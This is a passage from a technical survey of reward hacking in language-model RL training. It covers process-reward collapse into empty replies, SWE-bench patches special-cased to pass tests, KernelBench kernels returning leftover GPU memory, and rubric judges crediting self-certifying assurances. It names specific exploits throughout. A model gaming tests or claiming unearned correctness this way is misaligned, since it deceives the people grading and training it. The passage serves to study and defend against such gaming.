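The drawback of this safety is that every failed attempt ends with the same total, however far it got. For this reason, *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) drops the zero potential at the end, which weakens the guarantee but speeds up learning. Safe shaping has no effect in the standard form of GRPO, which compares total scores, because each total equals the task reward minus a constant. It can help only if the training method credits individual steps, so that the model gets its 0.6 when it reaches the halfway state.

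### Why learned step scores lack this guarantee

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that process reward models are a direct application of potential-based shaping and have the same guarantee. This is true only if the trainer also subtracts the step credit at the end, which ordinary training on step scores does not do.

When a model writes text, the state is the whole response so far, so any set of step scores can be written as differences in a potential equal to their running total. In the three-step solution above, the potential goes from 0 to 2.0, then 3.9, then 2.8. The scores have the right form, but the final potential is not zero, so a model that stops after the second step keeps 3.9, and one that writes only "Thank you." keeps the score for that phrase.

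To meet the condition, a trainer would subtract the running total when the response ends. The step scores would then total zero for both the finished and unfinished versions, and only a reward for the final answer could separate them. Shaping therefore cannot make training on step scores alone safe. The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the best policy for the task reward, and without a task reward every response would total zero. In the mixed runs, Cheng and colleagues supplied a task reward on a tenth of the problems but did not subtract the step scores at the end, so the guarantee did not cover those runs either.

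### Process rewards in 2026

In *PRPO*, Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026) saw a similar collapse when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on step scores alone. Its responses grew shorter until they were meaningless strings. They suggest this can happen even if the scorer doesn't favor short replies, because their setup credits each token only with the score of its own segment. A low-scoring but necessary opening therefore gets no credit for the success it leads to. If ten early tokens each have an advantage of −0.1 and a later one has 0.4, the negative advantages outweigh the positive one, and training makes the opening less likely. The model then reaches the good part less often. This hypothesis fits their run, but they did not test it against Cheng and colleagues' explanation.

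They also claim that the minimum rule prevents this collapse, but the failure Cheng and colleagues saw at step 270 suggests that the rule only delays it. Ding and colleagues' remedy adds the advantage of the final answer to the rescaled score of each segment. On the MATH500 benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 72.0% accuracy with this remedy, 71.4% with the minimum rule and 69.8% with ordinary GRPO. The method is sensitive to where it divides a response. When Ding and colleagues divided responses at random points, a smaller model scored 2.4% instead of 64.4%.

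The remedy does not fully remove the reward for an empty reply. Ding and colleagues rescale a segment score by subtracting 0.5 and dividing by 0.289, so a perfect score of 1 becomes 1.73. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, failing can lower the advantage by at most 1, so a "Thank you." with a segment score near 1 would still have a positive advantage. Ding and colleagues report no such collapse with the combined reward, but they stopped training early, and the problem took 270 steps to appear in Cheng and colleagues' run.

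Liu and colleagues use the process reward model only to find the first error in a failed solution. The correct part before that error earns a credit α between 0 and 1, and a correct final answer earns 1. A model gets α whether it stops before its mistake or goes on to make it, so stopping early doesn't increase its total reward. The method is again weak against replies that contain no work. If the process reward model finds no error in "Thank you.", the whole reply counts as correct and earns α. The update also discourages whatever follows the first error in a failed solution, so it would discourage nothing in that reply.

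Better error detection does not solve this problem. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, train a process reward model from final-answer labels, on the principle that a solution is only as sound as its worst step. The model finds errors better than earlier models trained from the same kind of label. But it scores each step without seeing the steps that follow, so two correct steps get the same score whether they begin a full solution or are all there is of an unfinished one, and no single score suits both cases.

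Some learned scores instead reward an agent for continuing too long. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) tests a model that predicts from a partial run whether a coding agent will succeed. Over 500 runs, the model's average score rose from 0.431 at step 10 to 0.852 at step 100, although the runs and their outcomes did not change. An agent trained on this score could earn more reward just by continuing. The paper concludes that the score is suitable for comparing runs at the same step but not as a general process reward.

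*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a web agent with the same incentive. It earned a separate reward for each step and kept filling in form fields without ever submitting the form. Rewarding steps only when the whole task succeeds prevents this, but it gives an agent early in training no signal, because all its attempts fail. The guide recommends rewarding progress only when a check of the website's actual state confirms it. Bonuses for efficiency should depend on success, loosely at first and strictly once the agent sometimes succeeds. An agent that earns confirmed progress can still stop and keep the credit, so the condition on the final state applies here too.

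The guide's preferred process reward comes from on-policy distillation, which uses no learned scorer. The model writes its own response, and the trainer compares the probability the model gave each token with the probability a teacher model gives it. The end of a response is also a token. A teacher that would normally continue after "Thank you." gives a low probability to ending there, so the model loses reward for stopping. The method is only as good as the teacher, and a teacher that often stops early would train the model to do the same.

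## Code tests that pass without working code

A test suite runs a program and checks its output, so grading doesn't have to rely on how promising the start of an unfinished program looks. But tests cover only the inputs someone chose, so a program can pass by handling just those inputs, and some programs have passed without computing anything.

### Tests that must fail before the fix

SWE-bench is a benchmark in which agents fix bugs in real Python projects. Each task starts from a problem reported on GitHub that the project's developers have since fixed. The agent gets the report and the old code, and submits a patch (a set of changes to the code). The benchmark's designers ran the project's tests before and after the developers' fix and kept two groups:

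- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the untouched code and pass after the reference fix.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both times, and catch patches that break something else.

A patch must pass both groups of tests, so each task has the null-response and reference controls built in. An empty patch leaves the code unchanged, so it fails the fail-to-pass tests and scores 0. The reference fix gets full marks. Scoring every empty response 0 would not suit τ-bench, where some tasks call for a refusal.

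The rule does not exclude a patch that satisfies only the selected tests. Zhu and colleagues give an example from seaborn, a plotting library that had trouble fitting a curve to data with missing values. The test deletes whole rows, so x and y are always missing together. One agent's patch removed the missing values from x and y separately and raised an error if different numbers of values remained. The patch passed the test, although it raises an error whenever only x has a gap. If x and y each have one gap in different rows, the patch raises no error and pairs values from different rows.

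Agents can pass code tests without working code in ordinary use. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents passed about 5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a correct patch. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of SWE-bench that people had checked by hand.

### A GPU program that computes nothing

In KernelBench, a model writes a kernel, a program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU), to replace an operation written in the PyTorch library. The grader runs both versions on the same random inputs, compares their outputs and measures the speedup.

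The original KernelBench grader ran the PyTorch version first, which left the correct answer in the GPU's memory. A kernel has to reserve memory for its own output, and torch.empty, a common PyTorch command for this, does not clear what is already there. If that memory still holds the correct answer, a kernel that writes nothing returns it. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists these kernels among the common forms of reward hacking on the benchmark. In *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), METR, which evaluates AI systems, removed one result that was far too fast and attributed it to this reuse of memory.

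*Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write kernels, points out that a half-finished kernel can pass too. If the kernel computes only part of the output correctly, the memory for the rest may still hold the reference's values. This is especially harmful when the reward depends on speed, because a kernel that computes less runs faster.

The Japanese company Sakana AI had this problem with its AI CUDA Engineer, a system that searches for fast kernels. In February 2025 it claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times, which outside analysts could not reproduce. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company admitting that the system had found a memory exploit that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. *Kernel Contracts* (2026), summarising a later Sakana paper, says the aggregate reported speedup on 200 KernelBench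 tasks dropped from 3.13 to 1.49 times.

To reveal this fault, the null response has to be a valid program, in this case a kernel that allocates an output of the right size and returns it without writing to it. An empty file would not have worked, because the grader would have found no kernel to run. *Kevin* fixes the fault by running the tested kernel before the reference computes an answer. A grader could also fill the memory with an impossible value before each run, which would expose any part the kernel failed to write.

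### Inputs that cannot change the answer

Clearing the memory does not help if the correct output is the same for every test input. Zhu and colleagues found this fault in some KernelBench tasks and gave two examples.

The function relu(x − 2) subtracts 2 from each number and replaces negative results with 0. If the grader draws x between 0 and 1, the result is always 0, so a kernel that only returns zeros passes. Drawing some inputs above 2 makes that kernel fail.

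A kernel can pass a test of mean(softmax(x)) without computing the softmax. Softmax turns n numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/n. A kernel that returns this constant is mathematically correct, so no choice of inputs can expose it, and the designer has to replace the task.

The reference control misses both cases. A tester can find them by running the reference on several inputs and flagging the task if the output never changes. Submitting a constant finds them only if the tester happens to choose the right one.

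Zhu and colleagues also found that KernelBench varied the numbers in its test inputs but not the inputs' shapes or memory layout, so a kernel could pass and still fail on an array of another size. To measure the effect, they had OpenAI's o3-mini look for flaws in three generated kernels for each of the simplest tasks and write tests to expose the flaws. They checked these tests by hand and ran them on all the kernels Sakana had released. KernelBench had overstated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points.

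That figure comes from one system's kernels and depends partly on what the task required. Writing a kernel for a single input size is a normal way to make it faster. *Kernel Contracts* treats such a kernel as wrong because the paper assumes an implicit requirement to handle every size of the declared kind. If the task asked only for the size in the prompt, some of the rejected kernels were acceptable.

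### Deleting code instead of repairing it

Researchers in automatic program repair met weak tests before language models wrote patches. Their systems tried many small changes to a faulty program and kept any version that passed its tests. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness*, rechecked the published results. GenProg, one of the best-known systems, had reported patches for 55 of 105 defects. Only 18 of these defects had a patch that really passed the tests, partly because some test scripts had checked a program's exit code but not its output. Only two had a correct patch. (Language models in training have exploited the same weakness by ending a program early with a success code, so that the tests reported a pass.)

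Qi and colleagues then built Kali, which can only remove functionality. It deletes code, makes a condition always true or always false, or makes a function return early. Kali found patches that passed the tests for 27 of the 105 defects, but correct patches for only three. A more elaborate system called AE got the same results. Passing the tests was therefore weak evidence that a system could repair programs.

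Deleting code is a stronger control than submitting an empty patch because it changes what the program does and can make a failing test pass. An empty patch can only reveal a task whose fail-to-pass tests already pass. Suppose a program wrongly rejects some valid files. Deleting the check that rejects them fixes the reported problem but also lets invalid files through. The fail-to-pass test then passes, and only a pass-to-pass test with an invalid file would catch the damage. Deletion therefore shows whether the tests check behavior that the bug report doesn't mention.

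An empty patch is always wrong when a task requires a change, but deleting code is sometimes the right repair, as it was for three of Kali's patches. Someone therefore has to inspect a deletion that passes before concluding that the tests are weak.

### Patches written to pass the tests

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, used a language model to look for wrong patches that pass. The audit covered 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified:

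1. Claude Sonnet 4 saw the bug report, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix. It wrote up to three patches per task that were meant to pass the tests without solving the problem.
2. The benchmark's grader ran the 127 patches in which the model was most confident. It accepted 25 of them, on 14 tasks.
3. Rajan compared the accepted patches with the reference fix. On three tasks the only accepted patches were the reference fix itself, apart from trivial differences.
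4. For the other 11 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote scripts that ran each patch and the reference fix on 6 to 12 inputs and compared the results.

All 11 tasks (22.4%) had accepted at least one patch that behaved differently from the reference. The audit's first version, from June 2026, reported 28.6% because it lacked the last two steps. A language model asked for a wrong patch may return a correct one, so an auditor cannot assume that every patch an attacker submits is wrong.

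The rate also depends on the attacker. Rajan repeated the audit with a stronger model, both with and without the excerpt from the reference fix.

| Attacker | Tasks that accept a patch with different behaviour | Tasks where it differs on an input the report describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, reference fix hidden | 32.0% | 10.2% |

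The last column is the stricter measure, because a patch that differs elsewhere may be a valid alternative. The percentages are shares of tasks with at least one bad patch, not false-positive rates for individual patches. The tasks were the first in the dataset's order and came from only two projects, astropy and Django.

Several of the accepted patches did almost no work:

- One Django task was about web responses that contain binary data. The patch returned the text "memoryview" for every input of the relevant type, which was the content the test expected.
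- A patch for a version comparison returned True for any version containing "dev", without comparing anything.
- Another patch checked whether one of two named tests was running and applied the fix only then.
- A patch for encrypted database connections set the required options only if a certificate had the same file name as in the test.

The Django patch returns a constant response, and it passed because the test used only one input. A second input with different content would have caught it. An empty patch would have failed on all of these tasks, so SWE-bench's built-in control could not have revealed any of the four.

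These patches came from a model that was trying to cheat. To see what passes in ordinary use, Rajan examined the data used to fine-tune SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding model. Its developers had kept only runs whose patches passed the tests. Rajan checked 873 patches that differed from the reference fix, and 19.4% gave a different result from that fix on an input the report describes. A language-model review judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. Across three model reviews, the figure ranged from 6.4% to 10.5%, but no person labelled these cases.

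One of the wrong fixes removed security checks from a login service. Another loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have. In a separate set of training runs from Nvidia, Rajan found two tasks whose tests covered only unrelated changes that the developers had made alongside the fix. An empty patch fails those tests, but a patch that makes the unrelated changes and ignores the reported problem gets full marks.

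Adding tests can close these gaps, but the new tests need checking too. Rajan had a language model write tests to block the bad patches, then ran them on the reference fix. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed on the reference fix. A useful new test must pass on the reference fix and fail on the bad patch, which is the fail-to-pass rule with the bad patch in place of the untouched code. A language-model judge was a poor substitute for running the tests. In one trial, it reported that seven of eight tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

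Rajan also tested graders of scientific outputs by damaging the reference results, for example by adding noise, cutting them short or filling them with a constant. This extends the earlier test of removing one entry from a correct ConditionalQA file. Of 40 graders, 35 accepted no clearly wrong output beyond their stated tolerance. Four accepted scaled or corrupted values. The remaining grader checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full marks to results whose locations were all "not a number". The language-model attackers had missed all five faults.

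### Random errors and errors a model can learn

Studies have reached different conclusions about how much a leaky grader harms training, partly because they test different kinds of error. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the response is correct. Systematic errors also depend on the task and on what the response contains, so a model may learn to cause them.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied mostly random errors. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each. With probability p, they reversed every test result in a group of responses, so each reward r became 1 − r. This reverses the sign of every advantage A but leaves its size unchanged. The average advantage is then

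(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A.

At an error rate of 20% (p = 0.2), training still pushes the model in the right direction on average, with 60% of the original strength. At every error rate up to 20%, the model's final score stayed within one percentage point of its score after error-free training. The 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the loss could be larger than one point.

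Reversing a whole group is a mild error because it preserves the differences between responses. When Plesner and colleagues instead reversed 10% of individual responses or tests, the best scores were about three to four points lower than with whole-group errors, though this rests on a few runs. They also replaced the tests with language-model judges that predicted whether the code would pass. Training reached 0.900 with real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. These were single runs, and the judges differed in the number and kind of errors they made.

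In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built systematic errors into a grader for decimal arithmetic. In one experiment, the grader accepted any response containing a chosen keyword. When the keyword was "Certainly", the model learned to begin with that word and still mostly reasoned correctly, but its accuracy levelled off below that reached with an error-free grader. When the keyword was "python", the model wrote Python-like code and made up the output, and its accuracy fell to almost zero.

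The grader's overall error rate did not predict the outcome. Some error patterns caused a collapse even though the false-positive rate was very low at the start. Rejecting correct answers in a certain format only delayed learning, because the model could switch to another format and still be right.

These errors were artificial. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied errors that occur naturally in MBPP, and registered the main analysis in advance. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 tasks with either the original tests, about three per task, or about 105 additional tests per task from MBPP+. Zhang did five runs of 400 steps with each set of tests.

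The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training than the larger test suite, but models trained with the larger suite scored only 0.20 percentage points higher on new problems. The upper confidence bound on that difference was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set beforehand. Results for two other small models were also within the limit.

Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that were rewarded for passing the original tests but failed the additional ones, and found that 47.6% were wrong. Most of the others failed because of defects in the additional tests or for other reasons unrelated to the model. In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so training reinforced only false positives. Still, the share of false positives did not grow during training. The untrained model already made the same kinds of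 mistakes, and on the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs were different.

Zhang's result does not rule out harm in larger models or longer runs, and it may obscure small losses on particular problems. On new problems whose original tests were leaky, models trained with those tests scored 1.6 points lower. However, five problems accounted for 60% of that difference, and the other two models did not clearly show the same drop.

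The scope of the errors probably explains much of the contrast with Egashira and colleagues' results. In their experiment, the same keyword earned a reward on every problem, so each success reinforced behavior that was also rewarded on the next problem. A wrong program that passes one MBPP task usually earns no reward on another. But the two studies also used different tasks and models, and neither varied scope alone.

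Many faults that reward inaction affect a wide range of tasks. A kernel that never writes its output could pass many KernelBench tasks, and ending a program early works against any test that checks only the exit code. Zhang's small difference is therefore little reassurance about these faults. A model that can read its tests might also learn to write special cases for their inputs, a general habit even though each patch is different.

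Zhang looked for leaks before training by sampling only 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measuring what share of those that passed the original tests failed the additional ones. This share predicted where false positives would earn rewards in training, with a rank correlation of 0.80, much as exposure predicted which exploits a model would adopt. But the samples contain only what the untrained model already writes. A trainer also needs to submit the same no-op program to every task, because a model that rarely writes one at first can quickly learn to if it passes almost everywhere.

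## Rubric credit for assurances without content

Test suites only work when a program can run the output. For medical advice or an explanation of a scientific result, trainers often write a rubric for each prompt and have a language-model judge apply it. Even a rubric with the right criteria can reward empty replies if the judge marks a criterion as met when nothing in the reply meets it.

### One verdict per criterion

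*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a judge. It receives the conversation and a numbered list of weighted criteria, and returns true or false for each criterion without explanation. Some criteria describe mistakes and have negative weights. The score is the total weight of the criteria marked true, divided by the total of the positive weights. For a question about how the pH of water depends on temperature, one criterion is that the response "explicitly states that the pH of pure water changes with temperature".

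A criterion such as "The response explains how pH depends on temperature" describes the response. The assurance "This response explains how pH depends on temperature" does too, so it may resemble the criterion more closely than a real explanation, which would be about water and heat. To reject the assurance, the judge has to notice that the explanation is missing, but a judge that returns only true or false doesn't have to point to an explanation.

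Suppose the task is to summarise a drug trial, and one criterion is "States the trial's main limitation". The table shows how a careless judge might grade three replies.

| Reply | Correct verdict | Careless judge |
|---|---|---|
| Empty string | Not met | Not met |
| "This summary states the trial's main limitation." | Not met | Met |
| "The trial lasted six weeks, so it cannot show whether the benefit persists." | Met | Met |

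The empty string gets 0 and the real answer gets 1, so the judge passes both the null-response control and the reference control. The assurance also gets 1, although a model could write it without reading the trial.

Suppose a GRPO group has eight replies to this prompt. Four name the right limitation, three name a wrong one, and one gives the assurance. Because the judge accepts the assurance, the mean score is 0.625. The assurance scores 0.375 above the mean, so training reinforces it. If the judge had rejected the assurance, the mean would be 0.5 and the assurance would score 0.5 below the mean.

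### Vacuous credit in medical advice

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, use the term "vacuous credit" for cases where a judge gives a high score on a criterion even though the reply completely omits the required information or action. The reply may instead offer an empty assurance, generic safety advice or a defensive qualification. In one example, a patient with a stent asks how often to have follow-up visits and whether this depends on the region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

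Fan and Yoon measure how much of a reply's score is vacuous credit by adding up the weights of the criteria that the judge credited but the reply omitted, then dividing by the total credit available. They count only complete omissions, so they exclude credit for wrong or incomplete answers.

In one study, Qwen3-8B was trained on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in one run and GPT-5.4-mini in another. A panel of three stronger models graded the results on separate test prompts and counted a criterion as met only if all three agreed. The training reward rose while the panel's scores fell. A stronger model checked the replies for supporting evidence and found that the judge gave credit for assurances without content throughout training. This credit may not explain the whole gap between the training reward and the panel's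 scores, because the two came from different prompts.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by having two judges grade the same replies every 20 training steps. In a medical run with Qwen3-8B, the training judge's score climbed to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. The share of criteria that only the training judge accepted grew during training and averaged about 40% over steps 400 to 600. This share also includes wrong and incomplete answers, so it is an upper limit on vacuous credit only if the stronger judge is right.

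Fan and Yoon tested more directly whether credit depends on content. They took 1,000 replies that the training judge had accepted and used GPT-5.5 to edit each one in two ways. One edit removed everything that met the criterion but kept the generic statements, and the other did the reverse. The table shows how often the judge still gave credit after each edit.

| Judge | Required content deleted | Generic statements deleted |
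|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Deleting the required content should have reduced the first column to nearly zero. GPT-5.5 may have left some of that content in, which could justify some credit. But GPT-4o-mini's two columns are so close that its verdicts depended only slightly on the content the criterion asked for.

Fan and Yoon also found that correcting a single award could change the sign of a reply's advantage, as in the example of the drug trial. In general, if an award is worth a share c of the rubric and the group has G replies, removing it lowers the reply's score by c and the group's mean by c/G. The reply therefore moves down relative to the mean by

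c(1 − 1/G).

For a criterion worth a fifth of the rubric in a group of eight replies, this is 0.175. Any reply that was above the mean by less than 0.175 ends up below it.

### Replies that claimed to be correct

Wang and colleagues compared two ways of preparing a small model for training on rubric scores. Both used a larger teacher model that could see the rubric. In supervised fine-tuning, the small model learned to reproduce the teacher's finished answers. In on-policy distillation, the small model wrote its own answers and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token.

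After 600 steps of rubric training on science questions, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the fine-tuned model's replies and 1.7% of the distilled model's for mentioning the rubric or describing their own correctness, structure or length. One prompt asked for a derivation of a Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probabilities of a physical system's states. In the printed excerpt, the fine-tuned model's reply states that it has presented the derivation, claims to be at least 7,000 words long and ends with "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave this reply a perfect 1.000. The distilled model's reply contained actual formulas and scored 0.648.

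A blanket assurance that every criterion is met can outscore a serious attempt, because the attempt gets credit only for the criteria it seems to meet. If the judge accepts assurances on a share f of the criteria and a real attempt meets a share p, the assurance scores higher when f > p. The same condition determines when silence scores better than trying.

Wang and colleagues then had the same judge, Qwen3-32B, regrade the flagged replies under stricter instructions. The judge could no longer give credit just because a reply claimed to be correct, and it had to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met. A second check removed credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or only asked for an answer. The scores below are averages over 4,096 replies from the fine-tuned model, of which 3,082 were flagged.

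| Stage | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Original grading | 0.830 |
| Regraded under the stricter instructions | 0.422 |
| After the check of the quotations | 0.404 |

The other replies kept their original scores, so the flagged ones lost about 0.57 each on average. The judge could therefore reject most of these claims once instructed to. It's unclear how much the demand for quotations contributed, because the same prompt also contained the rule against crediting claims.

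The distilled model's average fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only 1.7% of the replies were regraded, so the average could have fallen by at most 0.017. In a separate comparison on 500 held-out science questions, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini apply similar rules to every reply. The distilled models still scored higher, but by much smaller margins: 0.735 against 0.682 for the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.829 against 0.815 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

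The claims may have come from the fine-tuning data. The teacher was instructed to maximise the rubric score without mentioning the rubric, and Wang and colleagues suggest that it still vouched for some of its own answers. The student would then have been more likely to make such claims when rubric training began, and so more likely to encounter the judge's weakness.

In another run, they asked the teacher for a complete answer and did not tell it to maximise the score. The student still learned to write replies without content, this time in the form of outlines. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it told the reader to provide a quantitative example and discuss performance, and the judge gave it 30 points out of 30. By step 896, a search for lists of such instructions flagged 42.6% of replies, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

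### When every response gets full marks

At step 600 of the run with self-certifying replies, all eight replies to a prompt received full rubric credit in 41.2% of the groups. The rubric could no longer rank the replies in these groups, so every advantage based on it was zero.

A group can also reach full marks because the prompt is easy and all the answers are good, and then losing the ranking does little harm. But if the judge accepts assurances, empty replies already get full marks, so further training on the same scores doesn't reward a model for adding the missing content.

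In a tied group, even a minor part of the reward can determine which replies GRPO reinforces. For example, a length penalty would favour an assurance because it is usually shorter than a real answer.

Monitoring the share of groups with full marks takes no extra work. When it rises, a trainer should read some of the replies in those groups, because good answers and empty ones can both raise it.

### A control in the rubric's own words

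An empty string contains nothing that a judge could mistake for the required content. "Thought process:" is a better test, but it is unrelated to any particular criterion. The control for vacuous credit has to mention what each criterion asks for without providing it. A tester can write one as follows:

1. Turn each criterion into a claim that the reply meets it, such as "This summary states the trial's main limitation."
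2. Remove any part of the answer that the criterion gives away. The pH criterion states the fact it asks for, so copying it would be a correct answer. "This response explains how temperature affects the pH of water" contains no such fact.
3. Combine the claims into one reply, submit it and record the verdict for each criterion.

The grader should mark every criterion that requires information or an action as not met. The tester should treat criteria about style or length separately, because a short assurance may be clear and concise. The tester should also try an outline that tells the reader what to discuss, and a general claim that the response meets all the criteria. A model in training usually can't see the rubric, so it is more likely to learn to make a general claim that works on many prompts.

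The deletion test is a useful addition because its replies look more like real ones. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, recommends a similar test for judges of law exams, in which a real answer must lose the credit for a decisive reason when that reason is removed. Nagl also requires an empty answer, an off-topic answer and a copy of the case facts to score near zero.

If a judge fails the assurance control, a trainer can estimate the risk by sampling replies from the starting model and searching its fine-tuning data for similar claims.

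### Checking that the content is there

In Fan and Yoon's method, also called MetaRubric, the judge gives three scores per criterion instead of one. Satisfaction measures whether the reply meets the requirement, coverage measures whether it contains the required information or action, and support measures whether the reply and the permitted sources back it up. The criterion's score is the lowest of the three. A wrong sample size can get credit for coverage but not for satisfaction, while an assurance should get zero for coverage. But the same judge gives all three scores, so taking the lowest doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake in each.

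A second check has a small model answer multiple-choice questions using only the reply. One question is when a patient who hasn't improved should return, with options such as 2–3 days and 5–7 days. A reply that only claims to cover the timing doesn't help the small model choose.

MetaRubric also changes the prompts and the rubric during training. It pairs each prompt with a version that changes one relevant fact, such as the patient's age, so that a generic answer is less likely to suit both. It gives more weight to the types of criteria that the model often fails, and it rewrites ambiguous criteria. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". It accepts a new wording only if it keeps the original requirement and makes the judge agree more closely with reference judgments on held-out replies.

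On the difficult part of HealthBench, MetaRubric raised accuracy scores by 2.5 to 3.2 points over ordinary GRPO across three models. The evidence checks account for only part of this gain. For Qwen3-4B, removing them lowered the score by 1.2 points, while freezing the rubric's wording and weights lowered it by 3.2. Retraining the model on the final rubric gave 9.0 points, compared with 10.6 for ordinary GRPO and 13.0 for the full method, so clearer wording alone was not enough. Each result comes from one run, and another training algorithm, Dr. GRPO, reached 13.3 on the same model. These benchmark scores don't show how much credit the new reward still gives to assurances without content.

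Yang and colleagues instead hid a random part of each rubric at every training step. With about half the criteria hidden, the share that only the training judge accepted fell from 40.4% to 37.2% in the medical run and from 37.3% to 29.5% in a science run. Hiding criteria makes it harder to exploit a single criterion, but a claim to meet all of them still applies to whichever remain.

### The cost of asking for quotations

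Requiring a quotation does not by itself keep an assurance from earning credit, because the judge can quote the assurance. As Nagl points out, a string check shows only that a passage exists. The judge still has to decide whether the passage means what it appears to mean and whether it deserves credit. A law student, for example, may state a rule only to reject it.

Strict quotation rules can also reject correct work. In the version they used with GPT-4o-mini, Wang and colleagues required each quotation to match the reply exactly, including capital letters and punctuation, so a judge that dropped an apostrophe while copying a good passage would fail the check. Nagl therefore treats a failed quotation as an error by the grading system that should lead to another attempt or a human decision, never to a deduction. In training, repeating the judgment is the practical choice. Across the 4,096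 regraded replies, the separate quotation check lowered the average by only 0.018, so any losses it caused to correct work were small on average.

Some criteria can't be verified by quoting a single passage. If a reply should avoid recommending a drug, the evidence is the absence of that recommendation. In other cases the evidence is scattered. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes tool-use criteria that require checking every relevant tool call in a record averaging 49,400 tokens. A rule that demands one passage would reject a correct agent or let the judge rely on a single example.

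Wang and colleagues allow the judge to cite the whole response when a criterion applies to all of it. This protects correct work, but it also lets the judge accept a claim of completeness without quoting anything. Specifying in advance which criteria may use this exception would be safer.

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) sets different evidence rules for different types of criteria. Removing the evidence stage lowered agreement with human scores by 0.02 to 0.05 on four datasets of essays, summaries and other texts. These differences are about as large as the statistical uncertainty, so they show little except that evidence rules need not make ordinary grading worse. Hong and colleagues leave stronger evidence rules for holistic or implicit qualities to future work.

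### Whether stronger judges remove the problem

Better judges give less credit for assurances without content, but GPT-5.4-mini still accepted 69.8% of the replies after the required content was removed. Larger models do well on ordinary work. Peng and colleagues had judges check one criterion at a time and compared their verdicts with human labels using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of met criteria and the share of unmet criteria that a judge identifies correctly. The best judges scored 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on coding agents' work, close to the human annotators' 94.5% and 90.5%.

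Those figures don't measure how the judges would treat replies from a model trained to exploit them. Lyu and colleagues' experiments with maths judges show that a judge can be accurate on ordinary answers and still accept an exploit that a model learns to repeat. The assurance control is therefore necessary even for a judge that agrees with people as often as people agree with each other.

Another obstacle is that the stronger judge Yang and colleagues used was about 20 times as expensive as their training judge, so they could afford it only for periodic checks. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a model can exploit what the criteria leave out, so even a perfect judge would be limited by the rubric.

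Stricter instructions are easier to try first, because they cut the fine-tuned model's average score by about half without a change of judge. But Wang and colleagues applied them to replies from a model trained under the old instructions. A model trained under the stricter ones could learn a different kind of empty reply, so a trainer who adopts them should keep running the control on new phrases from that model's replies.

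## Rubrics that pay for the easy parts of a task

If a rubric simply adds up points, a reply can leave out the hardest and most important part of a task and still get most of the score, even when the judge makes no mistakes.

### How verdicts become a score

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a paper on how rubrics combine their criteria, describes the usual rule. Let wᵢ be the weight of criterion i, and let sᵢ be 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

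R = (sum of all wᵢsᵢ) / (sum of the positive wᵢ),

clipped to lie between 0 and 1.

An empty reply has no merits and no faults, so it scores 0 unless the rubric gives points for avoiding a fault. For example, an empty reply meets the criterion "does not recommend an unnecessary test" because it recommends nothing. The reward formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives credit for every fault avoided and counts all the weights in the denominator. If faults make up a share f of the total weight, an empty reply scores f.

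Mahmoud and colleagues trained on rubrics with no negative weights. HealthBench's rubrics do have negative weights, and the researchers also scored HealthBench answers with a method that gives credit for avoiding faults. This raised the untrained model's score from 0.212 to 0.474 on the same answers. For a single prompt, the new score is f + (1 − f) times the old one, where f is the score an empty reply would get under the new method. This is the inverse of the floor correction described for τ-bench. The published averages imply that an empty reply would get about a third of the points.

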